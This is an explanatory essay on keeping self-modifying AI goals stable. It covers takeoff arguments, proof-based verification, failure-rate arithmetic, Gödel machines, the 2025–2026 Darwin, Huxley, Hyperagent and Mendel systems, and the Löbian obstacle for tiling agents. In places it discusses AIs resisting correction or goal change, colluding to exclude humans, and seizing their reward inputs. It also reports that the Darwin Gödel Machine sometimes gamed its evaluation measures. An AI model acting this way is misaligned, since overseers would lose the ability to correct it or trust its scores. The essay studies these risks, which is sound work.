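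Yudkowsky gave a better reply in his 2006 chapter, where he argued that steady work can produce a sudden result. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on how many neutrons from each fission, on average, caused another fission. A chain reaction dies out if that number is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Yudkowsky imagined a similar number for self-improvement. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single improvement leads to about 1,700 in total (1 divided by 0.0006) and the process stops. If the figure is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. The programmers might test an AI just below the threshold, find it safe, and then make one more small change that takes it over the threshold.

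But Fermi's reactor also supports Hanson's position. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between layers 56 and 57. His team finished layer 57 and then pulled out the last control rod in stages, and Fermi predicted when the reaction would level off and when it would keep climbing. At one point an emergency rod dropped in and shut the reactor down early. The team could test in stages up to the threshold and cross it safely because Fermi could calculate the threshold from theory and because they could put the rods back. In 2008 nobody had a comparable theory of self-improving AI, and a takeoff might be impossible to reverse.

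However gradually the AI grows, at some point it becomes able to prevent the programmers from correcting it. They cannot test in advance how it will behave then, because any earlier test takes place while they can still stop it. Smaller steps would make the tests more informative, since little else would change between steps, but this difference would remain and might matter most.

Hanson answered that no AI would reach that position alone, because many others of similar strength would surround it. Yudkowsky objected that even if no AI surpassed the rest, the AIs together could surpass people and agree to exclude them. Hanson doubted this, since the AIs would depend on law and property to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. If he was right, people might be safe even among AIs whose goals nobody had managed to check. Yudkowsky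 did not trust such institutions to protect humanity and wanted a guarantee about the AIs' goals.

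## The verified chip: proof as a model for self-modification

Yudkowsky's model for such a guarantee was the way engineers check the design of a computer chip before making it. He described it in his 2006 chapter while answering a common objection to Friendly AI, that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint its programmers put there. He replied that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people murdered. Similarly, an AI that wanted to benefit people would expect a version of itself with other goals to benefit them less, so it would try to keep the goals it had.

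It might still damage them by accident, through an error in the new code. Yudkowsky offered proof as a protection against such accidents, not as a way to restrain an AI that already had other goals.

### How engineers prove a chip correct

The chip in his example has 155 million transistors, and its makers cannot patch it after it is made. In 1994 people discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong, a mistake that cost the company $475 million.

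To prove a design correct, a human engineer chooses lemmas, intermediate statements that lead to the final theorem. A complicated program called a theorem prover searches for the logical steps from one lemma to the next, and a much simpler program checks every step. In the multiplier proof, an engineer has to think of the crucial lemma, that T + A × B never changes. The prover can then work through the even and odd cases, and the checker can confirm the algebra.

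The engineer's help matters because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a prover has ten possible moves at each step, and the proof takes 20 steps. It might have to try 10^20 sequences, which would take about three million years at a million sequences a second. If the engineer supplies three lemmas that divide the proof into four stretches of five steps, the prover has to try at most 400,000 sequences, which takes less than half a second.

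The checker rejects any faulty step, so a mistake by the engineer or the prover does no harm. Lööw (2021), in *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, used a system of this kind, which lets people safely combine manual and automated proofs, to build provably correct hardware and software. The checker could also be wrong, but researchers can reduce that risk too. Myreen and Davis (2016), in *A Verified Lisp Implementation for A Verified Theorem Prover*, described proofs covering both a theorem prover and the programming-language system it ran on. Somebody still has to trust the program that checked those proofs, though it can be small enough for people to read.

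The 2006 chapter made chip verification sound more complete than it was. *Mechanized Formal Reasoning about Programs and Computing Machines*, a survey from 1996, shows how recently the field had been working on much smaller problems, and describes the use of such proofs in industrial processor design as experimental. One of its examples was by a student, Yuan Yu, who in 1991 formally described 80 per cent of the instructions available to ordinary programs on a Motorola processor. He used this description to verify compiled programs, including 21 of the 22 in a library for handling text. His proofs assumed that the processor carried out its instructions correctly. By 2006 manufacturers had gone further, but they generally proved only selected parts of a chip correct, such as its arithmetic circuits, and tested the rest in simulation.

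### Letting the AI choose the lemmas

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could do both the engineer's work and the prover's when it changed its own code. The AI would be inventive enough to find large new designs and their proofs, and a checker would make those proofs extremely reliable. This was one way an AI might remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many self-modifications. He did not develop the idea in the chapter, but referred readers to a related design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 2003.

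People could not keep choosing the lemmas themselves. If an engineer spent an hour on each of a billion rewrites, the work would take about 500,000 working years, and an hour is very optimistic. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, and human effort has always been the bottleneck in such projects.

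In a mailing-list message of September 2005, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but that people managed it by choosing the lemmas. He hoped that an AI might prove its own rewrites correct in the same way if it could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He accepted that this could be as hard as creating human-level AI, but creating such an AI was the aim.

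An AI may be able to improve its code well before it can prove theorems as well as a mathematician. Until it can, its programmers would have to verify the changes or prevent the AI from making them.

### What the AI would prove

Engineers prove that a chip carries out its instructions, but their proof doesn't cover whether its owner will use it for anything worthwhile. Yudkowsky limited the AI's proofs in a similar way. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 list of his positions, he called testing insufficient and wrote that a Friendly AI would never make a change that might alter its values, and that this guarantee had to hold through a billion changes in a row. The guarantee would apply to the AI's "internal search criterion for actions, rather than external consequences."

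A simple planning program shows the difference. The program lists possible plans, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The scoring rule is its criterion for choosing actions. Suppose the program rewrites itself to consider a million plans in the time it used to spend on a thousand. Its goals survive if the new version gives every possible outcome the same score as the old one did. This is a claim about two pieces of code, much like the claim that a circuit multiplies correctly, and a prover might establish it for all outcomes at once.

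The proof would not show that the program predicts outcomes correctly or that a high score is good for anyone. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky wrote that safety depends mostly on "proving the right thing", and that most goals that seem plausible at first would kill people even if an AI could prove them stable.

It can also be hard to say what it means for the scoring rule to stay the same. If the old version of the AI describes the world in terms of people and objects and the new one describes it in terms of atoms, the AI has to translate the rule. Somebody must define what counts as a faithful translation before anyone can prove that the AI has made one. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced a technical paper, gives a change to code affecting "the representation or interpretation of the goals" as an example of one that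 could be catastrophic.

Limiting the proof to goals does help with an objection by Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography. Cryptographers rely heavily on unproved mathematical claims. They cannot prove that their ciphers are hard to break, and many important code-breaking algorithms have no proof of correctness. Dai (2005), in *mathematical reasoning*, pointed out that an AI that changed itself only when it could prove the change was an improvement would be stuck with many of its original assumptions, because it could not drop an unproved assumption without first proving it false. More computing power might not help, because some natural mathematical questions may have no answer that follows from the usual axioms.

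But an AI can prove that a change leaves its goals alone without proving that the change is an improvement. It could test a new code-breaking method, find that it works well, and adopt it after proving only that the method cannot alter the scoring rule. If the method later failed, the AI would make mistakes but still pursue the same goals. The 2013 post recommended something like mathematical reasoning only for "certain particular types of self-modification during some developmental stages", which leaves room for using proof to protect the goals and testing to judge improvements.

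### The arithmetic of a billion changes

Yudkowsky's main reason for demanding proof was that small risks accumulate. Let p be the per-step failure probability, the chance that any one self-modification corrupts the goals, given that earlier ones did not. If p stays the same throughout, the chance that the goals survive N changes is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

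For a billion changes, this gives:

| Per-step failure probability | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 3 × 10^6 |
| 10^−9 | 1 | 63% | 3 × 10^9 |
| 10^−10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3 × 10^10 |
| 10^−11 | 0.01 | 1% | 3 × 10^11 |

If each change an AI makes to itself has a one-in-a-million chance of altering its goals, the chance that its goals survive a billion changes is about one in 10^434. To keep the total risk near 1 per cent, the probability of failure at each step has to be about 10^−11.

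The last column gives the number of trial rewrites that programmers would have to run without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than the one in the first column. If the rate were p, all n trials would succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. For a total risk of 1 per cent, the programmers therefore need about 300 trials for every change the AI will make.

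A fast computer might manage the 3 × 10^11 trials in the last row, though at a thousand per second they would take nine and a half years. The larger problem is that a rewrite with corrupted goals might pass its trial, as in the smiley-face example.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 post written with Kaj Sotala, argued that the institute should develop imperfect safety measures alongside its theory. It said a 40 per cent chance of partial safety was better than a 10 per cent chance of complete safety. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that people satisfied with a method that seemed 40 per cent likely to work would never examine it closely enough to discover that the real chance of disaster was nearly 100 per cent, not 60.

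### The risk that proofs share

Risks accumulate much less if the AI proves each change safe. In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a longer proof is no less reliable, because "There are no independent sources of failure." The same applies to a long series of proofs that use the same axioms. They all hold if the axioms are sound, but a flaw in the axioms could affect any of them. Yudkowsky did not consider certainty the critical property of a proof, since the axioms might contradict each other without anyone knowing.

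Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the axioms, the specification, the checker or the design of the chip has a flaw serious enough to ruin the AI's goals. The total risk is then at most 10 per cent, however many changes the AI makes. If the AI instead made changes without proofs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the total risk would pass 10 per cent after about 105,000 changes. An AI that made only a few hundred changes would be safer without proofs, if it had to choose between the two methods. Proof is therefore safer when the AI makes a long series of changes, and Yudkowsky's case for it depends on expecting such a series.

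The shared risk may be large. MIRI's 2013 essay gives two examples from cryptography. In 2007 a team published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later other researchers broke it, because the proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A machine checker would probably have caught that error. But it would not have helped with the essay's other example, in which attackers work out secret information from a computer's power consumption, because security proofs usually leave such physical effects out of the specification.

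The risk also stays constant only while the AI keeps the same axioms and checker, since each replacement may introduce a new flaw. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested treating changes to the checker separately, so that the AI could prove its other changes correct by assuming that the checker works. He already knew that logic makes it difficult for an AI to prove that its own checker works.

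Hardware can also fail at any step, for example if radiation flips a bit just as the checker is about to reject a faulty rewrite. Yudkowsky relied on such errors being very rare in a chip, but engineers can also repeat the check on separate chips. If three chips each had a one in a million chance of wrongly approving a rewrite, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three approving it would be one in 10^18. Repeating the check would not catch a mistake in the axioms, because every chip would use the same ones.

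### Whether the failures would accumulate

The formula gives near-certain disaster only if the chance of failure at each step stays roughly constant. An AI that improves itself might also become better at avoiding mistakes. Suppose the first change has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting the goals, the second one in 2,000, the third one in 3,000, and so on. The total risk over a billion changes is then about 2 per cent. If the chance stayed at one in 1,000, the goals would be unlikely to survive 5,000 changes.

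The result also depends on whether the failures have a common cause. An AI might check its changes by careful reasoning without formal proof, with a 90 per cent chance that its method is completely sound and a 10 per cent chance that it lets through one corrupting change in a million. The average risk for the first change is then one in ten million. Putting that figure into the formula gives almost certain failure after a billion changes, but the true risk is only 10 per cent, because the same method checks every change and its soundness does not vary between them. This is the same kind of shared risk that Yudkowsky valued in proofs.

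He worded his requirement to allow for this, writing in the 2013 post that the total probability of catastrophe should not have a "significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". Proof meets that condition if the axioms are true, but he did not show that every other method must fail it. He admitted this in the comment about imperfect safety measures, where he wrote that he had to do certain things because he hadn't yet thought of a way to avoid them. His arithmetic is a good reason to distrust a method with a small, constant error rate, but it doesn't show which methods have one.

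Later versions of the AI might also repair earlier mistakes, though the argument about the pill suggests that they would not want to. If a faulty rewrite left the AI wanting something harmful, it would resist going back to its old goals just as it had once resisted abandoning them. But an error might damage one goal and leave intact the AI's wish to be corrected, which Yudkowsky hoped in 2001 to build. The AI could keep a copy of its original goals and check itself against the copy from time to time.

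Such repairs would have to be very reliable. If one change in a million were corrupting, later versions would need to catch all but one in 100,000 of the errors to bring the total risk down to 1 per cent. The repair system would also be part of the AI, so a rewrite could damage it too.

The number of changes that matter may be smaller than a billion. Yudkowsky expected even a carelessly built AI to eventually become able to preserve its goals, so on his account only the changes before that point are dangerous. If there were 1,000 of them and each had a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, the total risk would be 1 per cent. Confirming that failure rate by testing would take about 300,000 trials, a millionth of the number needed for a billion changes.

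People might also decide not to let the AI rewrite itself at all. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build a smarter-than-human AI without self-improvement. Doing so would avoid the problems specific to self-modification, he said, but the builders would still have to give the AI the right goals.

### Systems that change by learning

All these calculations treat self-modification as a series of separate changes that an AI can examine one at a time. A commenter on the 2013 post remarked that any agent that takes in information about the world is constantly modifying itself. Another proposed counting only changes to an AI's source code as self-modification, and imagined an AI with fixed methods of thinking and deciding but changeable beliefs. Such an AI could not overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, even if it came to believe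 that it should. The commenter saw a difficulty with this design, however, because the AI's goal would be part of the fixed code but would make sense only in terms of certain beliefs, which could change.

A neural network is even harder to fit into the scheme. Training makes a very large number of tiny adjustments to the network's connections, each chosen because it improves performance on some examples. Nobody specifies what an adjustment must leave unchanged, so there is nothing to prove about it. The network also has no goals to preserve at the start of training.

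One could instead count each newly trained successor as a single self-modification. To keep the total risk over 20 generations to 1 per cent, each generation could have a failure probability of about one in 2,000. The programmers would need only about 6,000 failure-free trials to establish this, but each trial would mean training a successor and finding out whether it had kept the right goals, which would be impossibly expensive for a large system. Having few generations would not make the process safe by itself. If each had a one in 20 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure over 20 generations would be 64 per cent.

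Engineers could prove that the training program was free of errors, but that would not tell them what goals the network would learn. MIRI's 2013 essay raised the possibility of building an AI in layers and verifying only the top one, which would control the rest. This would make the proof much smaller. But the top layer might rely on learned parts of the AI to describe the outcomes of the plans it had to choose between. If those parts described a galaxy of molecular smiley faces as a galaxy of happy people, the top layer could follow its specification exactly and choose the smiley faces.

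## Two self-rewriting machines: one by proof, one by test

In 2006 Yudkowsky referred his readers to the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the design on paper in *Gödel Machines*, but nobody has yet built a useful one. In 2025 researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also rewrites its own code but uses tests instead of proofs. It ran for two weeks and made itself considerably better at programming.

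### What the Gödel machine has to prove

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both programs.

The designers supply the axioms. Some describe the hardware, for example that a certain counter goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others state what the designers know or assume about how the world responds to the machine's actions, which may be no more than a range of possibilities. The machine also needs axioms for its own initial code, the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and the definition of reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory, which only outside inputs can change, both equal 1. The last axioms define the utility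 function u, the quantity the machine tries to maximise, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Such a program can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory, so it cannot write an invalid proof. It also proposes a rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite if the proof ends with a statement of this form, where t is a moment slightly in the future:

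u(switch to the new program at t) > u(keep running the old program at t)

The right-hand side covers everything the old program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine expects to earn 100 units of reward with its present software and finds a rewrite worth 110. If further searching would find one worth 130, the inequality is false, and the machine should keep searching. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is worth more than waiting for an alternative. He argued that this takes later rewrites into account too, because the new program's value depends on how it will later change itself.

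The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, since the machine could prove from contradictory axioms that a ruinous rewrite was useful. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they wrongly imply that a robot's battery never runs out, the robot might prove that it should stop recharging. The machine must also reason about a successor that will rely on its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, studied agents with a "very similar" design and ran into an obstacle from Löb's theorem.

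### What the rule leaves open

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky considered how a machine with limited computing power might choose its rewrites. It could not find the best possible rewrite, and accepting any rewrite that was good enough would be too weak a standard. He also wrote that "Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified."

He did not elaborate in the post, but one gap is that the rule compares a rewrite with what the machine would otherwise do, so a machine with a poor search has a low standard to beat. If it would earn only 10 units by keeping its old program, it may switch to a program worth 11 that permanently deletes the proof searcher, even if a better search would have found one worth 1,000. Schmidhuber acknowledged that his optimality result is relative to the machine's initial proof searcher. He also offered a version of the rule that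 lets the machine accept any rewrite it can prove is no worse, which would admit many more programs. The designers cannot work out from either version what kind of program the machine will become.

They also have to choose the utility function themselves. Schmidhuber considered whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that promised enormous rewards. He answered that it could do so only if the replacement was useful according to the current one. This condition would protect a bad goal too, as with Yudkowsky's pill.

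Schmidhuber's own examples show that the proof has little to do with whether the goal is worthwhile. In one, the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly activating a pleasure centre as fast as it can, so it deletes most of its software, including the proof searcher. In another, it spends 10 years of a 100-year life building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it. People's need for those resources would count against the plan only if the utility function took people into account.

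The two reward bits could cause a similar problem. Only outside inputs can change them, but a machine that acts on the world might seize the device that sends those inputs and hold both bits at 1. It could then prove, correctly, that this maximised its utility. Yudkowsky mentioned the same fault in AIXI in the discussion under his 2013 post. AIXI is a theoretical agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and Schmidhuber compared it with his own design.

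### Why nobody has built a useful one

The first difficulty is the time it takes to find a proof. Schmidhuber's search gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the programming language has 100 instructions, a ten-instruction program gets 1/10^20 of the time. If that program needs a million steps to write the proof, the whole search could take about 10^26 steps, or three billion years at a billion steps a second.

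Schmidhuber could still call the search "asymptotically optimal", because the factor of 10^20 does not grow as the problems get harder. He hoped the machine would get rid of such factors by proving that it should adopt a faster search. But it has to find that first proof with the slow search, unless the designers give it a good start. His paper ends by asking which theorems the designers should add to the axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

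Ten years after the first version of that paper, building a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work", according to his collaborator Bas Steunebrink in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says a feasible version "remained elusive" until powerful agents based on language models arrived. The best-known of those agents do not use the proofs.

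A faster search would not help where there is no manageable proof to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that considers adding a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and on the tasks it will face, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Axioms could describe every connection in the model, but the obvious way to derive its answers from them would be to calculate what it does on each task, which amounts to running the test. Schmidhuber's machine can already run a program and record the output as a theorem, but such a theorem covers only that run.

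This is an obstacle to proving that a rewrite is useful. Yudkowsky's narrower proof, that a rewrite doesn't change the system's goals, would avoid it. But someone would first have to find the goals in the code, and a system built around a language model contains no written statement of them that a prover could use.

Schmidhuber thought these limits mattered little, because if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either." But engineers routinely adopt improvements they cannot prove useful, by trying them and seeing whether they work.

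### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself. It consists of coding agents, which are Python programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Because an agent is itself software, it can edit a copy of its own code.

In each round, a fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks, followed by 50 more if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, the most promising agents went on to 200 tasks.

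A working agent joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The best agent in the main run had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. Without the archive, each new agent replaced the last, and the machine improved less because a bad change made later improvements harder.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. This gap is unsurprising, because a score on 50 tasks can easily be six or seven points off by chance, and choosing the highest of many such scores favours agents that scored well by luck.

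The improvement was real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, about twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original agent's 20. Some of the new features were simple, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it. Others changed how the agent worked, such as making several attempts at a task and using a language model to pick the best.

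Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They supervised the runs, kept a record of every change, and did not use the resulting agents for real software development. They found no sign of malicious behaviour. But according to Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the system sometimes gamed the measures the researchers used to judge it, and they could see this from the recorded changes.

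The agents changed the code around the language model, including their tools and working methods, but not the model itself. This is a much smaller kind of self-modification than Yudkowsky or Schmidhuber had in mind. Retraining the model could change what it was inclined to do in ways nobody could see by reading the code.

### The successors of 2026

The experiment depended on the assumption that agents that score higher at programming are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with how well its best descendant did. In runs of the Darwin design, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

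Their own design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore judges an agent by the combined results of its family, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 15 each, so that the family solves 60 of 180, or 33 per cent. Another agent solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36, which brings the family to 52 per cent. The machine would be more likely to build on the second agent. Its estimates correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent scored 56.7 per cent, against 53.3 for the Darwin design, a difference of two tasks. The clearer gain was in computing time, which fell by more than half.

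Schmidhuber co-authored this paper, which describes the search for formal proofs as potentially intractable. It also includes a theorem showing that a machine with an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be could make the same choices as his earlier Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters, and that researchers can repeat every trial under the same conditions. The new machine has only estimates from tests, so it does not inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee.

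In the Darwin design, a fixed procedure turned test results into instructions for the next change. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite that procedure too, which let the method work outside programming. Its score at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, although the first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Agents that had developed on paper review and robotics tasks were also better at producing improved agents for grading mathematics. The researchers wrote that they had not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

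A further successor, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks for mistakes that recur across several tasks and compares agents from different families that have tried the same task. By changing only the code around a small open model, it raised the model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent, above that of GPT-5, a far larger model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9 per cent with the same code.

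### What testing gained and lost

These researchers built working machines by giving up proof. This let them use language models that nobody knows how to describe with useful axioms, and adopt improvements that nobody could have proved beneficial. Within three years of the first such systems, a method of this kind had come close to a perfect score on a standard programming test.

Relying on tests instead of proof removed the assurance that each change was for the better, but this did little harm in these experiments, because a bad agent only wasted some computing time and its parent was still in the archive. Schmidhuber had designed his machine for a harder case, in which it has only one life and cannot go back. He wrote that testing a long-term strategy there might take the machine's whole life, and "afterwards life would be over." Proof was meant to replace such tests. Yudkowsky expected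 takeoff to be a case of this kind, which the Huxley-Gödel theorem does not cover because it assumes that trials can be repeated.

There are also far too few tests to establish the failure rate of about one in 10^11 per change that the earlier calculation requires. If an agent attempts 200 tasks without doing harm, its designers can be 95 per cent confident only that it does harm on fewer than 1.5 per cent of similar tasks. And the benchmarks measured only whether the software worked, not whether the agent did harm. A Gödel machine with programming success as its utility function would also ignore harm, and could prove that it was pursuing its goal well.

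The two designs differ more in what they can safely leave open to change. A Gödel machine may rewrite even its proof searcher and its utility function, because the new versions must first pass a check that uses the old ones. A machine that relies on tests needs an evaluator it cannot alter, since otherwise it could raise its score by making the tests easier. The main hyperagent experiments kept the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers suggested going further and giving such a system an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it. That part would still need a way to recognise a dangerous change, and it would have to remain out of reach of agents that were getting better at programming.

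## Tiling agents: can an agent prove its successor safe?

An agent might be designed, like a Gödel machine, to rewrite itself only when it has a proof in favour of the change. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that in the most straightforward design of this kind, an agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, was the first detailed attempt to meet the demand for proof.

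A tiling agent approves successors that share its goals and its way of deciding, generation after generation, like tiles across a floor. Tiling is closely related to reflective consistency, a property an agent has if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding after examining it. An agent that cannot approve a copy of itself either lacks this property or cannot show that it has it.

### The simplest case

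Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal, G, is that the reservoir never overflows. The default setting of the gates is safe but generates little electricity, so the program looks for better settings. It has a complete description of the dam, the river and its own code, and it reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G (b → G).

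The program now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. By that rule, it must first prove that building the successor leads to G. It can read the successor's code and see that the successor will take an action b only if T proves b → G. It then needs one more step, from "T proves b → G" to b → G itself. If □φ stands for "T proves φ", the program needs

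□φ → φ

for every φ of the form b → G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required an agent to approve its successor without foreseeing each action, because an agent that could work out everything its successor would do and prove each action safe would have little need for a successor. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The first program's designers relied on the same step. They believed that T's theorems were true, so they expected a program that acted only on those theorems to be safe. Fallenstein and Soares studied a similar agent and wanted it to be able to justify its successor with the same argument its designers had used to justify the agent.

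### Why the agent cannot trust its own theory

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. In symbols, with T ⊢ meaning "T proves":

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

In other words, T can show that a proof of φ would be trustworthy only if it can prove φ anyway.

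The derivation uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences by giving every sentence and proof a number. The derivation also needs three facts about T. First, whenever T proves a sentence, it can prove that the sentence is provable in T, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Second, T can prove that first fact about itself. Third, T can prove that if it proves both x and x → y, then it proves y.

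Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. It can then prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), because that is what L means.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because T has proved line 1 and can combine it with a proof of L.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the same kind of combination.
4. □L → □□L, because T can prove that it has proved L.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
7. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
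8. L, because line 7 is what L says.
9. □L, because T has just proved L.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot do this. Restricting φ to claims about safety doesn't help, because T would then prove every such claim. The dam program would prove that closing all the gates in a flood keeps the reservoir from overflowing, and might close them. In the version Fallenstein and Soares studied, the agent would prove that its successor's default policy was the worst possible policy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

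Changing the agent's rule so that an action is acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves it acceptable, does not avoid the problem. The change is meant to let the agent rely on proofs without claiming that they are all correct, but the new definition guarantees that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every action acceptable, including closing the gates.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), describes some everyday forms of the difficulty. In one, adapted from the tiling paper, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs before it can act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does and knows what checking the proof will show, but it still has to fetch the proof and check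 every line. In another, the machine has a short proof that a longer proof exists, but the longer one would take too long to write out.

The designers could handle both cases by letting the machine act on "T proves A" as well as on A. But this would not help if the machine had proved "either A is true or T proves A" without proving either part separately. It also would not help if the machine needed a claim about every whole number and had proved only that T could prove the claim for each number individually.

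Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory might avoid that last problem, and Weaver gave a short argument that none can. Let A(n) be the statement that proof number n in T is not a proof of 0 = 1. For any n, either A(n) is true and can be proved in T by checking that one proof, or T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves that A(n) is provable in T for every n. If T could then prove that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind can do.

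*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle affects not only theories of arithmetic but also the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use. These logics make assumptions about knowledge much like the three facts about proof above, and they become inconsistent if an agent can also form sentences like L. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

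### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest workaround is for each agent to use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T0 be ordinary set theory, whose axioms are enough for nearly all of mathematics. T1 is T0 with extra axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same kind of axioms about T1.

Suppose the dam program uses T2 and considers a successor that uses T1. The successor will take an action b only if T1 proves b → G. T2 has an axiom that T1's theorems are true, so the program can conclude b → G and approve the successor. The successor can approve a third program that uses T0 in the same way. The third program can still adjust the gates, but T0 has no axiom that any theory's theorems are true. The third program therefore cannot use this argument to approve a fourth, even an exact copy of itself.

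An agent that starts with T7, as in Fallenstein and Soares's example, can rewrite itself seven times. In their model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent uses up a level whenever it relies on its own future decisions. An agent making a thousand decisions a second would use up a billion levels in less than twelve days.

The designers could start with 10^100 levels, which would outlast any machine. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also objected that each generation would be worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones, and always wins eventually. If T0 is the standard theory of whole numbers, it can prove that the player beats a hydra of any particular height, but only T1 can prove it for all heights at once.

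An agent that started 10^100 levels up would lose only theorems far more exotic than this one, and a dam program would probably not need them. A more serious problem is that the agent replaces its way of deciding every time it relies on a successor, which is the opposite of reflective consistency.

### Chains that never run out

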